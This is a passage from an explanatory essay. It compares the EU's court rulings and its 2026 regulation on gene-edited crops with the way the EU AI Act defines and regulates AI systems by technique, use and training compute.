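# EU Rulings on Gene-Edited Crops as a Precedent for Defining AI by Technique or by Use

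## The 2018 ruling that made gene-edited crops GMOs

On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that crops bred with new gene-editing methods are genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and must meet all the requirements of EU GMO law. Crops that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, an older and much less precise practice, stayed exempt. In the ruling, Case C-528/16, *Confédération paysanne and Others*, the court based this distinction on how breeders had made a plant. The EU legislature has since softened the ruling's effect with a 2026 regulation.

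Any law on a new technology needs a trigger, a test that decides when its rules apply. A process trigger depends on how someone made a thing, a product trigger on the properties of the finished thing, and a use trigger on what people do with it. Lawmakers can likewise regulate artificial intelligence based on how developers build a system, what the system can do, or the purpose it serves. For them, the crop ruling is a precedent only as a policy example, because the Court was interpreting a directive on organisms and its judgment doesn't bind anyone who interprets AI law.

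### How breeders change a plant's DNA

A mutation is a change in the sequence of an organism's DNA. Mutations arise spontaneously in every generation, and breeders have always kept the plants with useful ones. Random mutagenesis speeds this up. Breeders expose plants or cells to radiation or to a chemical that damages DNA, the cells repair the damage imperfectly, and the breeders search the altered plants for the few worth keeping. They do not choose where the mutations occur, and a treated plant usually carries many besides the one they want. They can treat a whole plant or part of one (in vivo), or treat cells in a laboratory dish and regrow a whole plant from them (in vitro). The difference between these two methods later led to a second judgment.

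In targeted mutagenesis, the breeder chooses where to change the DNA. A tool such as CRISPR cuts it at that sequence, and the cell leaves a small change there when it repairs the cut, sometimes by copying a template that the breeder supplies. The finished plant contains no gene from an unrelated species. In transgenesis, by contrast, the breeder inserts genetic material from a species that cannot cross with the plant, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to certain insects. Most people mean transgenic crops when they talk about GM food.

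### Process triggers, product triggers and Canada

The EU's GMO rules depend mainly on how a plant was made, whereas Canada's start from the plant itself. Since 1996, Part V of the Canadian Seeds Regulations has required an authorisation before anyone releases seed of a "plant with novel traits". The trait must be new to cultivated populations of the species, according to Inf'OGM, a French news service on GMOs and seeds, and the authorities consider what the plant might do in the environment, such as spread as a weed or pass its genes to related plants. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, over 25 of them conventionally bred. The EU's GMO law would not normally have required an assessment of those conventionally bred plants.

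The agency sees no inherent risk in gene editing that would justify a safety assessment of every edited plant before release. It found that editing causes about as many unintended genetic changes as other breeding techniques, or significantly fewer. Since editing can also produce plants genetically identical to conventional ones, it concluded that Canada should regulate edited plants by their traits, like everything else breeders produce.

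Canada's system differs from Europe's less than it appears to. Jennifer Kuzma, who co-directs the Genetic Engineering and Society Center at North Carolina State University, argued in *Nature* in 2016 that framing the debate as product against process is "neither logical nor scientific". A plant's traits, including harmful ones, depend partly on how breeders made it, and most regulatory systems, including Canada's, mix the two tests. The Canadian agency requires an authorisation for any plant that contains foreign DNA, whatever its traits. This is formally a product test, because a laboratory can detect foreign DNA in the finished plant, but the DNA is there because of the method. Kuzma also thought that people who argue about what should trigger regulation are often arguing about how much regulation they want. Calls for a product trigger have continued. Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022)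 described process-based rules as "no longer fit for purpose" in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*.

### Directive 2001/18 in three steps

EU law on releasing GMOs is based on Directive 2001/18 of March 2001. A plant covered by the Directive needs an authorisation, which requires an environmental risk assessment, and then labelling, traceability and monitoring. Authorisation can be slow, and the Amflora potato, a transgenic variety for industrial starch, took thirteen years to get through. Whether the Directive covers a plant therefore matters a great deal, and working that out takes three steps.

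Article 2(2) defines a GMO as any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or the natural reshuffling of genes. Even this wording mixes product and process, because the alteration is a feature of the plant while the test of naturalness concerns how it came about.

Part 1 of Annex I A then gives examples of methods that always count as genetic modification, including recombinant nucleic acid techniques, in which scientists join pieces of genetic material into new combinations and insert them into an organism. Part 2 lists what does not count: in vitro fertilisation, natural processes such as the transfer of DNA between bacteria, and polyploidy induction, which multiplies a plant's sets of chromosomes. Mutagenesis is in neither part.

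The word "mutagenesis" appears in Annex I B, the list of exemptions. Under Article 3(1), the Directive does not apply to organisms from mutagenesis, or from certain kinds of cell fusion, provided that the breeder used no recombinant nucleic acid molecules and no GMOs from non-exempt methods. The annex gives only the word, with no date and no distinction between old and new methods. In recital 17, one of the numbered statements of purpose at the head of the Directive, the legislature wrote that the Directive should not apply to organisms from certain techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that "have a long safety record". While all commercial mutagenesis was random, it mattered little how the annex was read alongside the recital.

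### The French lawsuit

France had copied the exemption into its Environmental Code. In March 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a union that defends small-scale farming, and eight associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the Prime Minister's refusal to repeal it. They also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant rapeseed bred by mutagenesis and a moratorium on all herbicide-tolerant plants bred that way. They called such rapeseed and sunflower varieties "new hidden GMOs", according to European Seed's *So, What Did The Advocate General Bobek Say Exactly?* (2018).

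The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) records the applicants' fear that weeds would acquire the resistance gene and that farmers would then spray more herbicides, and more kinds of them. The applicants also feared unintended mutations elsewhere in the plant's DNA and a build-up of carcinogenic molecules or endocrine disruptors in food crops. The Prime Minister and the agriculture minister replied (paragraph 22) that any such risks come from growers' cultivation practices, not from the properties of the modified plant. They added that mutations from targeted methods resemble spontaneous or random ones, and that breeders can remove unintended mutations by crossing. Their point about growers is in effect an argument for a use trigger, and their point about similar mutations is in effect an argument for a product trigger, but the Directive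 offered little basis for either.

The Conseil d'État was more worried than the ministers. It accepted that decades of in vivo mutagenesis had created no identified risks. But it thought nobody could determine the risks of the newer herbicide-resistant varieties with certainty, because the only assessments so far had come from the approval procedure for the herbicides. In October 2016 it referred four questions to the Court of Justice.

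No gene-edited crop was on sale, although the case became famous as the gene-editing ruling. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier (2020), in *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis*, point out that the only herbicide-resistant seeds at issue in the EU's common catalogue of plant varieties came from random mutagenesis of cells in the laboratory. The catalogue held no herbicide-resistant variety from targeted mutagenesis.

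### The Court's reasoning

The fifteen judges began with the definition (paragraphs 27 to 38) and found that all mutagenesis produces GMOs. A mutation alters genetic material, and breeders who cause one with radiation, chemicals or genetic engineering alter it in a way that does not occur naturally. Part 1 of Annex I A does not list mutagenesis, but that list only gives examples. Besides, an exemption for mutagenesis would be pointless if its products were not GMOs. The ruling therefore made decades-old varieties bred by mutagenesis legally GMOs too, and only the exemption separated them from edited plants.

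Here the Court applied its usual rule of reading exceptions strictly (paragraph 41). It found the word "mutagenesis" inconclusive and turned to recital 17 for the legislature's intention. In paragraph 48, it gave two reasons for treating new methods differently from old ones. First, directly modifying an organism's genetic material can achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene (transgenesis), so the risks might be similar. Second, the new methods allow breeders to produce modified varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those of random mutagenesis. Both reasons closely follow what the Conseil d'État had written when it referred the case, and the judges do not appear to have tested the science themselves.

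The Directive aims to protect health and the environment in accordance with the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a possible danger before science can fully evaluate it. The Court concluded that exempting every form of mutagenesis would defeat that aim (paragraphs 51 to 54). The exemption therefore covers only organisms from methods that breeders conventionally use for various purposes and that have proved safe over a long period. It excludes methods that appeared or mostly developed after 2001, including targeted mutagenesis.

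Paragraphs 79 to 82 got much less attention. In them, the Court held that because the EU had not regulated the exempt organisms, each member state may do so, as long as it respects EU law, in particular the free movement of goods. A national government could thus impose GMO-style duties on varieties produced by conventional random mutagenesis. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier thought commentators had slightly overrated the ruling's importance for gene editing and had largely missed this threat to conventional breeding and to trade within the EU.

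### Bobek's opinion

Advocate General Michal Bobek had advised the Court to read the exemption more broadly in an opinion delivered on 18 January 2018. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution in important cases but does not judge them, and the judges are free to reject the proposal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), a press summary, Bobek reached many of the conclusions the judges later did, including that mutagenesis can produce GMOs and that member states may regulate the exempt ones. But he thought the exemption covered whatever counts as mutagenesis at the time of the dispute, including new techniques, subject only to the limit in Annex I B on recombinant nucleic acid molecules and other GMOs. That limit matters for gene editing because laboratories often deliver CRISPR into plant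 cells on a piece of recombinant DNA and breed it out later. Some edited plants would therefore have had a doubtful status even on Bobek's reading.

Bobek argued that the meaning of legal terms can change with technology. Courthouse News quotes his opinion's comparison with the word "vehicle", whose legal meaning expands as people invent new ones. Fixing the meaning of such words at the date of enactment would be a "singularly originalist approach", which is rare in Europe. In his view, the applicants also wanted the Court to redraft the Directive, which is a job for an expert legislature. A 2001 cut-off would also be hard to apply to a technique that was safe in 2001 but used in only a few laboratories, or to one that was modified slightly in 2005.

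Other lawyers read the Directive as the Court eventually did. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, commissioned Krämer's reply to Bobek, *The genome editing technique is covered by Directive 2001/18* (2018).

### The problem of identical plants

The judgment dismayed plant scientists. Some called it "catastrophic" and "absurd", according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018). The blog also quoted Stefan Jansson, a professor who had grown a gene-edited cabbage and photographed it the day before the ruling and again afterwards. "It's still the same plant," Jansson told *Nature*, and wondered whether to remove it.

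Suppose one breeder irradiates rapeseed and gets a plant with one gene disabled, and another breeder later uses CRISPR to make exactly the same change. Once both have crossed out any stray mutations, the two plants may have the same DNA. They would then be alike as crops and as food. Yet the irradiated plant is exempt and the CRISPR plant needs an authorisation, even though an inspector could not tell them apart by testing them. If the purpose of the law is to protect health and the environment, it is hard to see what treating these two plants differently achieves.

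Defenders of the ruling usually reply that this complaint should be directed at the legislature. Vives-Vallés and Collonnier observe that EU courts ordinarily read exceptions strictly and consider a law's purpose, and that legal scholars had predicted most of the Court's reasoning. They conclude that the ruling on new techniques was neither groundless nor surprising in law, and that scientifically it is just as objectionable as the EU's whole GMO regime. This seems right, except that the Court could also have adopted Bobek's reading, because the word in the annex is unqualified and the decisive limit came from a recital, which has no binding force of its own.

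The defence from precaution is more interesting because it gives a reason to care about process at all. A regulator does not know in advance whether a new plant matches a familiar one. A method's long record is indirect evidence about its typical products, and a new method has no such record. The Court's remark about rate and quantities also supports this defence, since many more new varieties may reach the fields in a given year, even if each edited plant is as safe as its conventional counterpart. But this is a reason to watch a new method closely for a while, and a much weaker reason to require full authorisation for an edited plant whose only change is already known from a conventional variety. The evidence was also thin, since the Court worked from the Conseil d'État's account, and the Canadian agency's later review found editing no worse than conventional methods for unintended changes.

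### The 2023 ruling on cells in the laboratory

Bobek's question about the slightly modified technique soon arose in practice. In February 2020 the Conseil d'État applied the 2018 ruling and gave the French government six months to list the exempt methods. It considered that random mutagenesis of cells in vitro had appeared, or mainly developed, after 2001, so its products were GMOs subject to the full Directive. The French authorities drafted a decree saying so but never adopted it. *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, attributes this largely to the European Commission, which opposed separate rules for in vivo and in vitro mutagenesis. The farmers' union and the associations went back to court to enforce the decision, and the Conseil d'État again referred the matter to the Court of Justice, in Case C-688/21.

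France's High Council for Biotechnology had advised that cells repair DNA damaged by radiation or chemicals through the same mechanisms in a dish as in a living plant. But growing cells in a dish also causes additional genetic changes, called somaclonal variation, which are more frequent than spontaneous mutations. This raised the question of whether a court should consider only how the radiation or chemical alters the DNA, or everything the procedure does to the plant.

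The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2023), dated 7 February 2023, takes a position between the two. A new method does not inherit the exemption merely because its mutagen works in the same way as an old one, since breeders could then obtain quite different organisms under the exemption (paragraphs 51 to 54). But if any change to an old method cost it the exemption, breeders could hardly adapt their methods and the exemption would lose most of its effect (paragraph 55). Paragraph 56 therefore sets a comparative test, under which a modified method loses the exemption only if someone establishes that its new features are likely to cause genetic changes that differ, in their nature or in the rate at which they occur, from those of the established method. This is still a process trigger, but it depends on the kind of DNA change the process tends to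 produce.

The Court held that somaclonal variation does not count under that test, because the legislature had never treated laboratory culture as decisive (paragraphs 57 to 63). For example, in vitro fertilisation is outside the GMO rules, and cell fusion between plants that can cross is exempt, although it always takes place on isolated cells. Organisms from in vitro random mutagenesis thus keep the exemption if the same technique has a long safety record in vivo. This is a neat reading of the statute, but it means the Court disregarded a known source of extra mutations because of what legislators had assumed in 2001, without assessing its risks. The Court also left open whether a long safety record requires experience from open fields or whether laboratory research can establish one.

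Both camps welcomed the judgment. Euroseeds, in *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis* (2023), greeted the "long-awaited legal clarity" for varieties that had been on the market for years. IFOAM Organics Europe, representing the organic farming movement, took the judgment as confirmation that gene editing falls under the Directive in *European Court of Justice decision on ‘in vitro’ mutagenesis strengthens 2018 ruling*. The seed companies were responding to the outcome, and the organic farmers to the reasoning, which repeats the 2018 judgment almost point by point.

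Spranger (2023) made the strongest claim for the two rulings in *Ad hoc expert opinion on the judgment of the European Court*, a legal opinion for Germany's nature conservation agency. Spranger argued that if even an established technique can create new risks when breeders combine it with something else, nobody can assume that small edits by new techniques are harmless. Spranger also held that the precautionary principle has Treaty rank, and that an ordinary revision of the Directive was therefore unlikely to cross the limits the Court had set. The EU legislature later exempted many edited plants by ordinary legislation, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1388.

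## The EU's new law on gene-edited plants, 2019 to 2026

In November 2019, the Council, where ministers from the EU's governments meet to pass laws, responded to the 2018 ruling. It asked the European Commission, which drafts the laws, to study the legal status of new genomic techniques (NGTs) by 30 April 2021 and to propose new rules if the study showed they were needed. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, treats many gene-edited plants as conventional because of what their DNA looks like. But breeders must still declare how they made the plant, and some duties depend on the method.

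### From study to Regulation

The Commission published its findings, the *Study on the status of new genomic techniques under Union law* (2021), one day before the deadline. Its press release, *Biotechnologies* (2021), called the GMO legislation of 2001 "not fit for purpose" for the new techniques. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) summarises why. The full risk assessment could be disproportionate for edited plants, given how much evidence on their safety already existed, and authorities had trouble enforcing the rules because laboratories could not always tell an edited plant from a conventional one. According to the Swiss academy SCNAT's summary, *EC study on new genomic techniques*, the Commission also questioned whether similar products with similar risks should face different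 levels of oversight. Plant scientists had made much the same objection to the 2018 ruling.

On 5 July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. In cisgenesis, the breeder inserts DNA that ordinary crossing could also have introduced. The proposal would exempt plants with limited changes (category 1) from GMO law. All other plants made by these techniques (category 2) would stay under GMO law, but with a more flexible risk assessment. Transgenic plants would remain under the existing rules.

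Parliament and the Council disagreed about how many changes a category 1 plant could have. In February 2024 Parliament voted to drop the limit on the total number, while the Council wanted to keep it and raise it for plants with more than two sets of chromosomes. Their negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025 (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, 2026), and both institutions adopted the Regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules, and the Commission has to write detailed application requirements.

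The biggest change from the proposal is that the final text bars herbicide-tolerant NGT plants from category 1. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), herbicide tolerance only made category 2 plants ineligible for incentives such as faster risk assessment. The final text also bars plants meant to produce a known insecticidal substance from category 1. The legislators also limited the number of changes within a single protein-coding sequence, and replaced a flat cap of 20 changes per plant with one that rises with the number of chromosome sets.

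### The detection problem

A laboratory can recognise a transgenic plant by its foreign DNA, but a small edit, such as the loss of a single nucleotide (a building block of DNA), does not show how it arose. Recital 8 cites a 2023 report by the European Network of GMO Laboratories, which found that no analytical method can distinguish products with identical DNA sequences by how they arose.

*Detection, identification and quantification of NGTs in EU authorization procedures* (Purnhagen, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the old law unworkable for small edits. An applicant for a GMO authorisation must supply a method that detects the change, identifies it as the result of a particular modification, and measures how much of the modified material a product contains. It is often possible to detect a small edit, but not to identify it as the result of a particular modification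 if the same change could have occurred naturally.

To get round this, other researchers had suggested first identifying a rice variety by a "fingerprint" of many small DNA differences, then looking for the known edit. But a plant of the same variety with a natural mutation at the same place would give the same result. Breeders also cross useful changes into many other varieties, which destroys the original fingerprint. Europe has more than 100 lines of a single transgenic maize, MON810, for example. Purnhagen and colleagues conclude that only legislation can solve the problem.

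The Regulation solves part of the detection problem. Category 1 plants no longer need a GMO detection method. Applicants for category 2 plants must still provide one, but can ask for adapted performance requirements if they justify the change. To get category 1 status, though, a breeder must submit information on the techniques used. Authorities often cannot check this information in the plant, so they will depend on breeders' records.

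### The criteria for category 1

The Regulation covers only plants, including some algae, made by targeted mutagenesis, cisgenesis or both. Any DNA that breeders use must come from the breeders' gene pool, which is all the genetic information in the species and in others that can cross with it, even if only with advanced laboratory techniques. But breeders may insert foreign DNA temporarily, as long as none remains in the plant they release. This settles a point that Bobek's reading of the old Directive had left in doubt.

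Annex I then sets out when a plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one:

- **Targeted mutagenesis.** Each change must be a substitution or insertion of at most 20 nucleotides, or a deletion of any size. A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes. Changes in introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein, and in regulatory sequences, which control a gene's activity, do not count towards the three.
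- **Cisgenesis.** The breeder may insert a continuous DNA sequence from the gene pool, substitute one for the plant's own sequence, or invert or move a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA. In addition, either the resulting combination must already occur in the gene pool, or the change must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. Creating a chimeric protein, one joined together from parts of separate proteins, counts as an interruption.
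- **Total.** All these changes together may not exceed 20 per monoploid genome.

A monoploid genome is one basic set of chromosomes. Rice has two sets and bread wheat has six, so on a literal count rice may carry 40 changes and wheat 120, although Annex I does not specify whether the same edit on two matching chromosomes counts once or twice. The Commission can amend these criteria without a new law, but only if it publishes evidence that they no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce.

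Annex II excludes a plant from category 1, however small the edit, if the breeder intends it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The legislators excluded these plants because careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators (recitals 19 and 20).

A breeder needs an official decision confirming that a plant is category 1 before releasing it, even for a field trial. A national authority handles requests for field trials, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, examines requests to go straight to market. Each has 30 working days to check whether the plant meets the criteria, without assessing its risks. Offspring from ordinary crossing keep the status without another check.

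Category 1 plants then need no GMO authorisation or GMO food labels, but Parliament and Council kept some duties specific to them. Seed and other reproductive material must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number. A public database lists each plant with a summary of the techniques used and the patent information the breeder must provide. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, although accidental or technically unavoidable traces do not break the organic rules. Ordinary seed and food law also applies.

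### Four plants under the Regulation

Suppose a breeder uses CRISPR to insert 15 nucleotides into a crop to make it tolerate drought. A second breeder inserts 40 nucleotides from a bacterium. A third changes a few nucleotides with CRISPR so that the crop survives a herbicide. A fourth treats seeds with a chemical and, by extraordinary luck, gets the same DNA sequence as the first breeder.

| Plant | Covered by the Regulation? | Meets Annex I? | Excluded trait? | Outcome |
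|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-nucleotide insertion with CRISPR | Yes | Yes | No | Category 1 |
| 40-nucleotide insertion from a bacterium | No, transgenic | Not applicable | Not applicable | Full GMO law |
| Small CRISPR edit for herbicide tolerance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Category 2 |
| First plant's sequence, from a chemical | No, exempt method | Not applicable | Not applicable | Conventional |

The second plant fails because of where its DNA came from. If the 40 nucleotides had come from a wild relative that can cross with the crop, the change would have counted as cisgenesis, and the plant could have qualified for category 1 if it met the other conditions. The plant is also excluded from category 2, which has a more flexible assessment.

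For the third plant, the trigger is what the breeder intends the edit to do. This comes close to a use trigger, since the legislators were worried about how farmers would spray the crop. But the rule depends on the breeder's intention regardless of what farmers later do, and an edit can have effects the breeder did not intend. *Combining AI and new genomic techniques to 'fine-tune' plants* (Juhas, Rodekohr et al., 2025) mentions an edited lettuce with 150 percent more ascorbate (vitamin C) that also tolerated the herbicide paraquat better. If the breeder of such a lettuce wanted only the extra vitamin C, Annex II does not seem to exclude it. The Regulation also does not affect herbicide-tolerant crops from random mutagenesis, like the rapeseed that the French farmers' union went to court over, although the legislators accept in recital 19 that the risks arise "regardless of the breeding technique".

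The first and fourth plants are genetically identical, but the first breeder must apply for category 1 status, label the seed and keep it out of organic farming, while the fourth breeder has none of these duties. The review article *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* describes the new law as a shift from the production method to the final plant's genetic characteristics. This description is accurate only for the step that separates category 1 from category 2. The production method still determines whether a plant must go through that step at all, and the exclusions for intended traits apply after it.

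### Does counting changes measure risk?

The Commission defended its limits in a technical paper, *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023). Its officials reviewed 90 scientific publications to determine the type, size and number of mutations in conventionally bred plants. They did not study what the mutations do, because they expected similar changes to carry similar risks whatever technique had caused them. The officials set no limit on the size of deletions because radiation sometimes deletes hundreds of thousands of nucleotides at once.

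Insertions of random sequences are usually shorter than ten nucleotides, though some reach about fifty. The officials settled on 20 partly because of a calculation by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each position in DNA can hold one of four nucleotides, which gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of length 20. That is far more than the number of positions in a crop's genome, so a random sequence of this length is probably new to the plant. A much shorter one probably occurs somewhere in the genome already. The Centre put the boundary between the two cases at 19 to 21 nucleotides.

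The cap of 20 changes has a looser basis. Viable plants from random mutagenesis typically carry 30 to 100 mutations, but breeders find it hard to combine many specific ones. Low-gluten wheat, for example, needs so many that traditional methods have not been effective, while gene editing has reduced the gluten efficiently. The Commission chose 20 to keep such complex plants out of category 1, though the final text's higher cap for wheat may allow some of them to qualify.

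France's food safety agency, ANSES, objected that the criteria ignore changes in a plant's biological functions, so risks to health and the environment remain possible. Parliament asked EFSA to review the objection, and EFSA's panel sided with the Commission in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024). The panel calculated that a maize plant acquires 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations in every generation and that random mutagenesis raises the number by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Commission's 30 to 100, but a limit of 20 is low by either estimate. The panel called the limit conservative and had found no additional hazards from the new techniques. It also acknowledged that the exact number was a risk-management decision and that the criteria "are not meant to define levels of risk".

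Mundorf, Simon and Engelhard (2025) criticize the Commission's reasoning in *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants*. The three work at Germany's nature conservation agency, which had commissioned Spranger's legal opinion. They compare the reasoning to a lottery, where some set of numbers always comes up, but the chance that it will be the set you picked is tiny. Similarly, 20 random mutations are common, but conventional breeders would need an unrealistic number of generations to produce 20 chosen ones. In one real example they give, researchers used gene editing to insert 18 nucleotides into a rice gene so that its protein carries a tag of six identical amino acids, which makes the protein easier to purify. Breeders could hardly achieve this by conventional means, but the insertion is short enough for category 1.

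Mundorf and colleagues were especially concerned about AI, which can help design proteins that have never existed in nature. Under the 2023 proposal, a breeder could have placed 20 insertions of 20 nucleotides almost side by side in one gene, enough to code for about 140 new amino acids. The limit of three changes per protein-coding sequence now reduces this to 60 inserted nucleotides, or 20 amino acids. The limit does not cover regulatory sequences, where a small edit can greatly alter how much of a protein the plant makes.

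Juhas and colleagues, from Testbiotech and the Aurelia Foundation, tested this route on paper. They asked ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot that much stronger models have since surpassed, to design an insecticidal maize that would meet the proposed criteria. Maize naturally makes a protein that disrupts insects' digestion, but only for a short time after an attack. The chatbot suggested disabling three regulatory elements that limit the gene's activity, so that the plant would make the protein constantly and in larger amounts. The researchers had to correct some of its suggestions by hand. The experiment shows that a design can fit under the threshold, but nobody grew the plant to test whether it would work or do harm.

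The final law would probably catch this maize under Annex II, because the protein is a known insecticidal substance. In *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?*, Bohle, Schneider and colleagues (2024) describe a related design, a patented method that changes 20 nucleotides in a maize gene for a microRNA, a short molecule that silences other genes. The altered molecule would switch off an essential gene in the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize. The law's treatment of this design is less clear, because it is open to argument whether a newly designed microRNA is a "known" insecticidal substance.

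The critics are right that the number of changes is a poor guide to danger, and EFSA did not claim otherwise. The case for treating edited plants as equivalent to conventional ones is strongest when a conventional plant with the same change already exists, and weakest when only gene editing could produce the combination of changes. But a single new mutation caused by radiation can also be harmful, and the EU does not require a GMO risk assessment for it. If a plant's functions are what matter, regulators should logically assess worrying traits in all new plants, as Canada does. Juhas and colleagues instead want NGT plants assessed case by case, which would keep the technique as the trigger for regulation and make that trigger stricter.

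### What remains of the process trigger

One can also object to the Regulation for the opposite reason, that it still singles out a technique. If only a plant's characteristics triggered regulation, as Gould and colleagues called for, the breeders of the first and fourth plants in the example would have the same duties.

For Parliament and Council, choice is a better answer to this objection than safety, since they themselves describe category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones, with comparable risks. Some farmers and food companies want to avoid gene editing whatever its risks, and the seed label and database let them do so (recital 34). Organic farming has always been defined partly by its methods. The legislators left open whether the new techniques fit its principles and banned category 1 plants from it pending further consideration. A rule meant to protect this choice has to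 depend on how the plant was made, because that is what the buyer cares about. It also needs trustworthy paperwork, because an inspector who finds unlabelled seed with a 15-nucleotide insertion may be unable to prove that anyone edited it.

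## How the EU AI Act defines its subject: technique, use and training compute

On 21 April 2021, eight days before it published its study of gene-edited plants, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its definition of an AI system determines which software the Act covers, and most of its duties depend on what people use that software for. Separate rules for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation went into training them.

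### From a list of techniques to the capacity to infer

The Commission's draft defined an AI system as software that was built with a technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written. It also listed statistical approaches, search and optimisation. This was mainly a process trigger, and a very broad one, because much ordinary software uses statistics or optimisation.

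In December 2022 the Council removed the annex and the statistical methods. Its version covered only systems that worked with some autonomy and used machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to achieve their objectives. In June 2023 Parliament dropped the techniques from the definition and turned to the wording of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that were trying to agree on a common definition.

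The final Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD definition. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. Since adaptation is optional and most automated programs have some autonomy, it is mainly the word "infers" that separates AI systems from other software. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the definition applies whether a system infers by logic, from labelled examples or by trial and error.

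The Act still refers to techniques in recital 12. The recital describes inference partly as the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and it names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. The Court of Justice could give this recital weight, as it did with recital 17 in the crop case.

### What falls outside the definition

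Recital 12 also excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people, but people write the rules of expert systems too. One way to reconcile this exclusion with covering expert systems is to exclude a program that works through a fixed checklist and include one that combines many rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, though the recital does not make this distinction itself.

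In February 2025 the European Commission approved draft guidelines meant to clarify the definition, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), and it issued the final version that July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to update them, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. They exclude four kinds of software from the definition: basic data processing, classical heuristics such as a traditional chess program's search rules, simple predictions such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from the historical average, and systems that improve mathematical optimisation.

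The last group has caused the most trouble, because the guidelines give as examples linear and logistic regression, which are old statistical methods for fitting a simple formula to data. The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but thinks they do not go beyond basic data processing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that systems based on logistic regression were now excluded. Data Protection Report (2025), in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*, a commentary for lawyers, wrote more cautiously that these methods "could fall out of scope". The caution seems justified, since the passage is about optimisation, while a bank uses regression to make predictions. Data Protection Report also found no obvious logic in the choice of examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties took a similar view in *AI system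 definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

### Duties that depend on use

Counting as an AI system has few consequences on its own. Companies that supply or use the system must support their staff's understanding of AI, but the heavier duties depend on use. Article 5 bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and systems that generate images or text.

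A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, exam grading, border control and credit decisions. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task or otherwise does not materially influence decisions. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

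The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component". According to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, so a component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the definitions of an AI system or a general-purpose model, the compute threshold in Article 51, or the uses in Annex III.

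The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the harmonised standards by the time of the update.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if it intends the system for that purpose, or if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable result and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. So even a ban on a use can depend on how developers built the system and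 what it can do.

Technique also matters elsewhere in the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must meet quality criteria for training data only if they trained a model on data; otherwise, the criteria apply only to testing data. The Omnibus also added an annex that sorts AI systems by technology, from expert systems to generative AI. The annex looks a little like the 2021 list, but it is used only to specify which systems an independent assessment body is qualified to check.

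### One loan decision made by three programs

Suppose someone applying for a bank loan spends 45 percent of their income on debt payments and has missed three payments in the past year. The bank could use any of three programs to decide whether to approve the loan.

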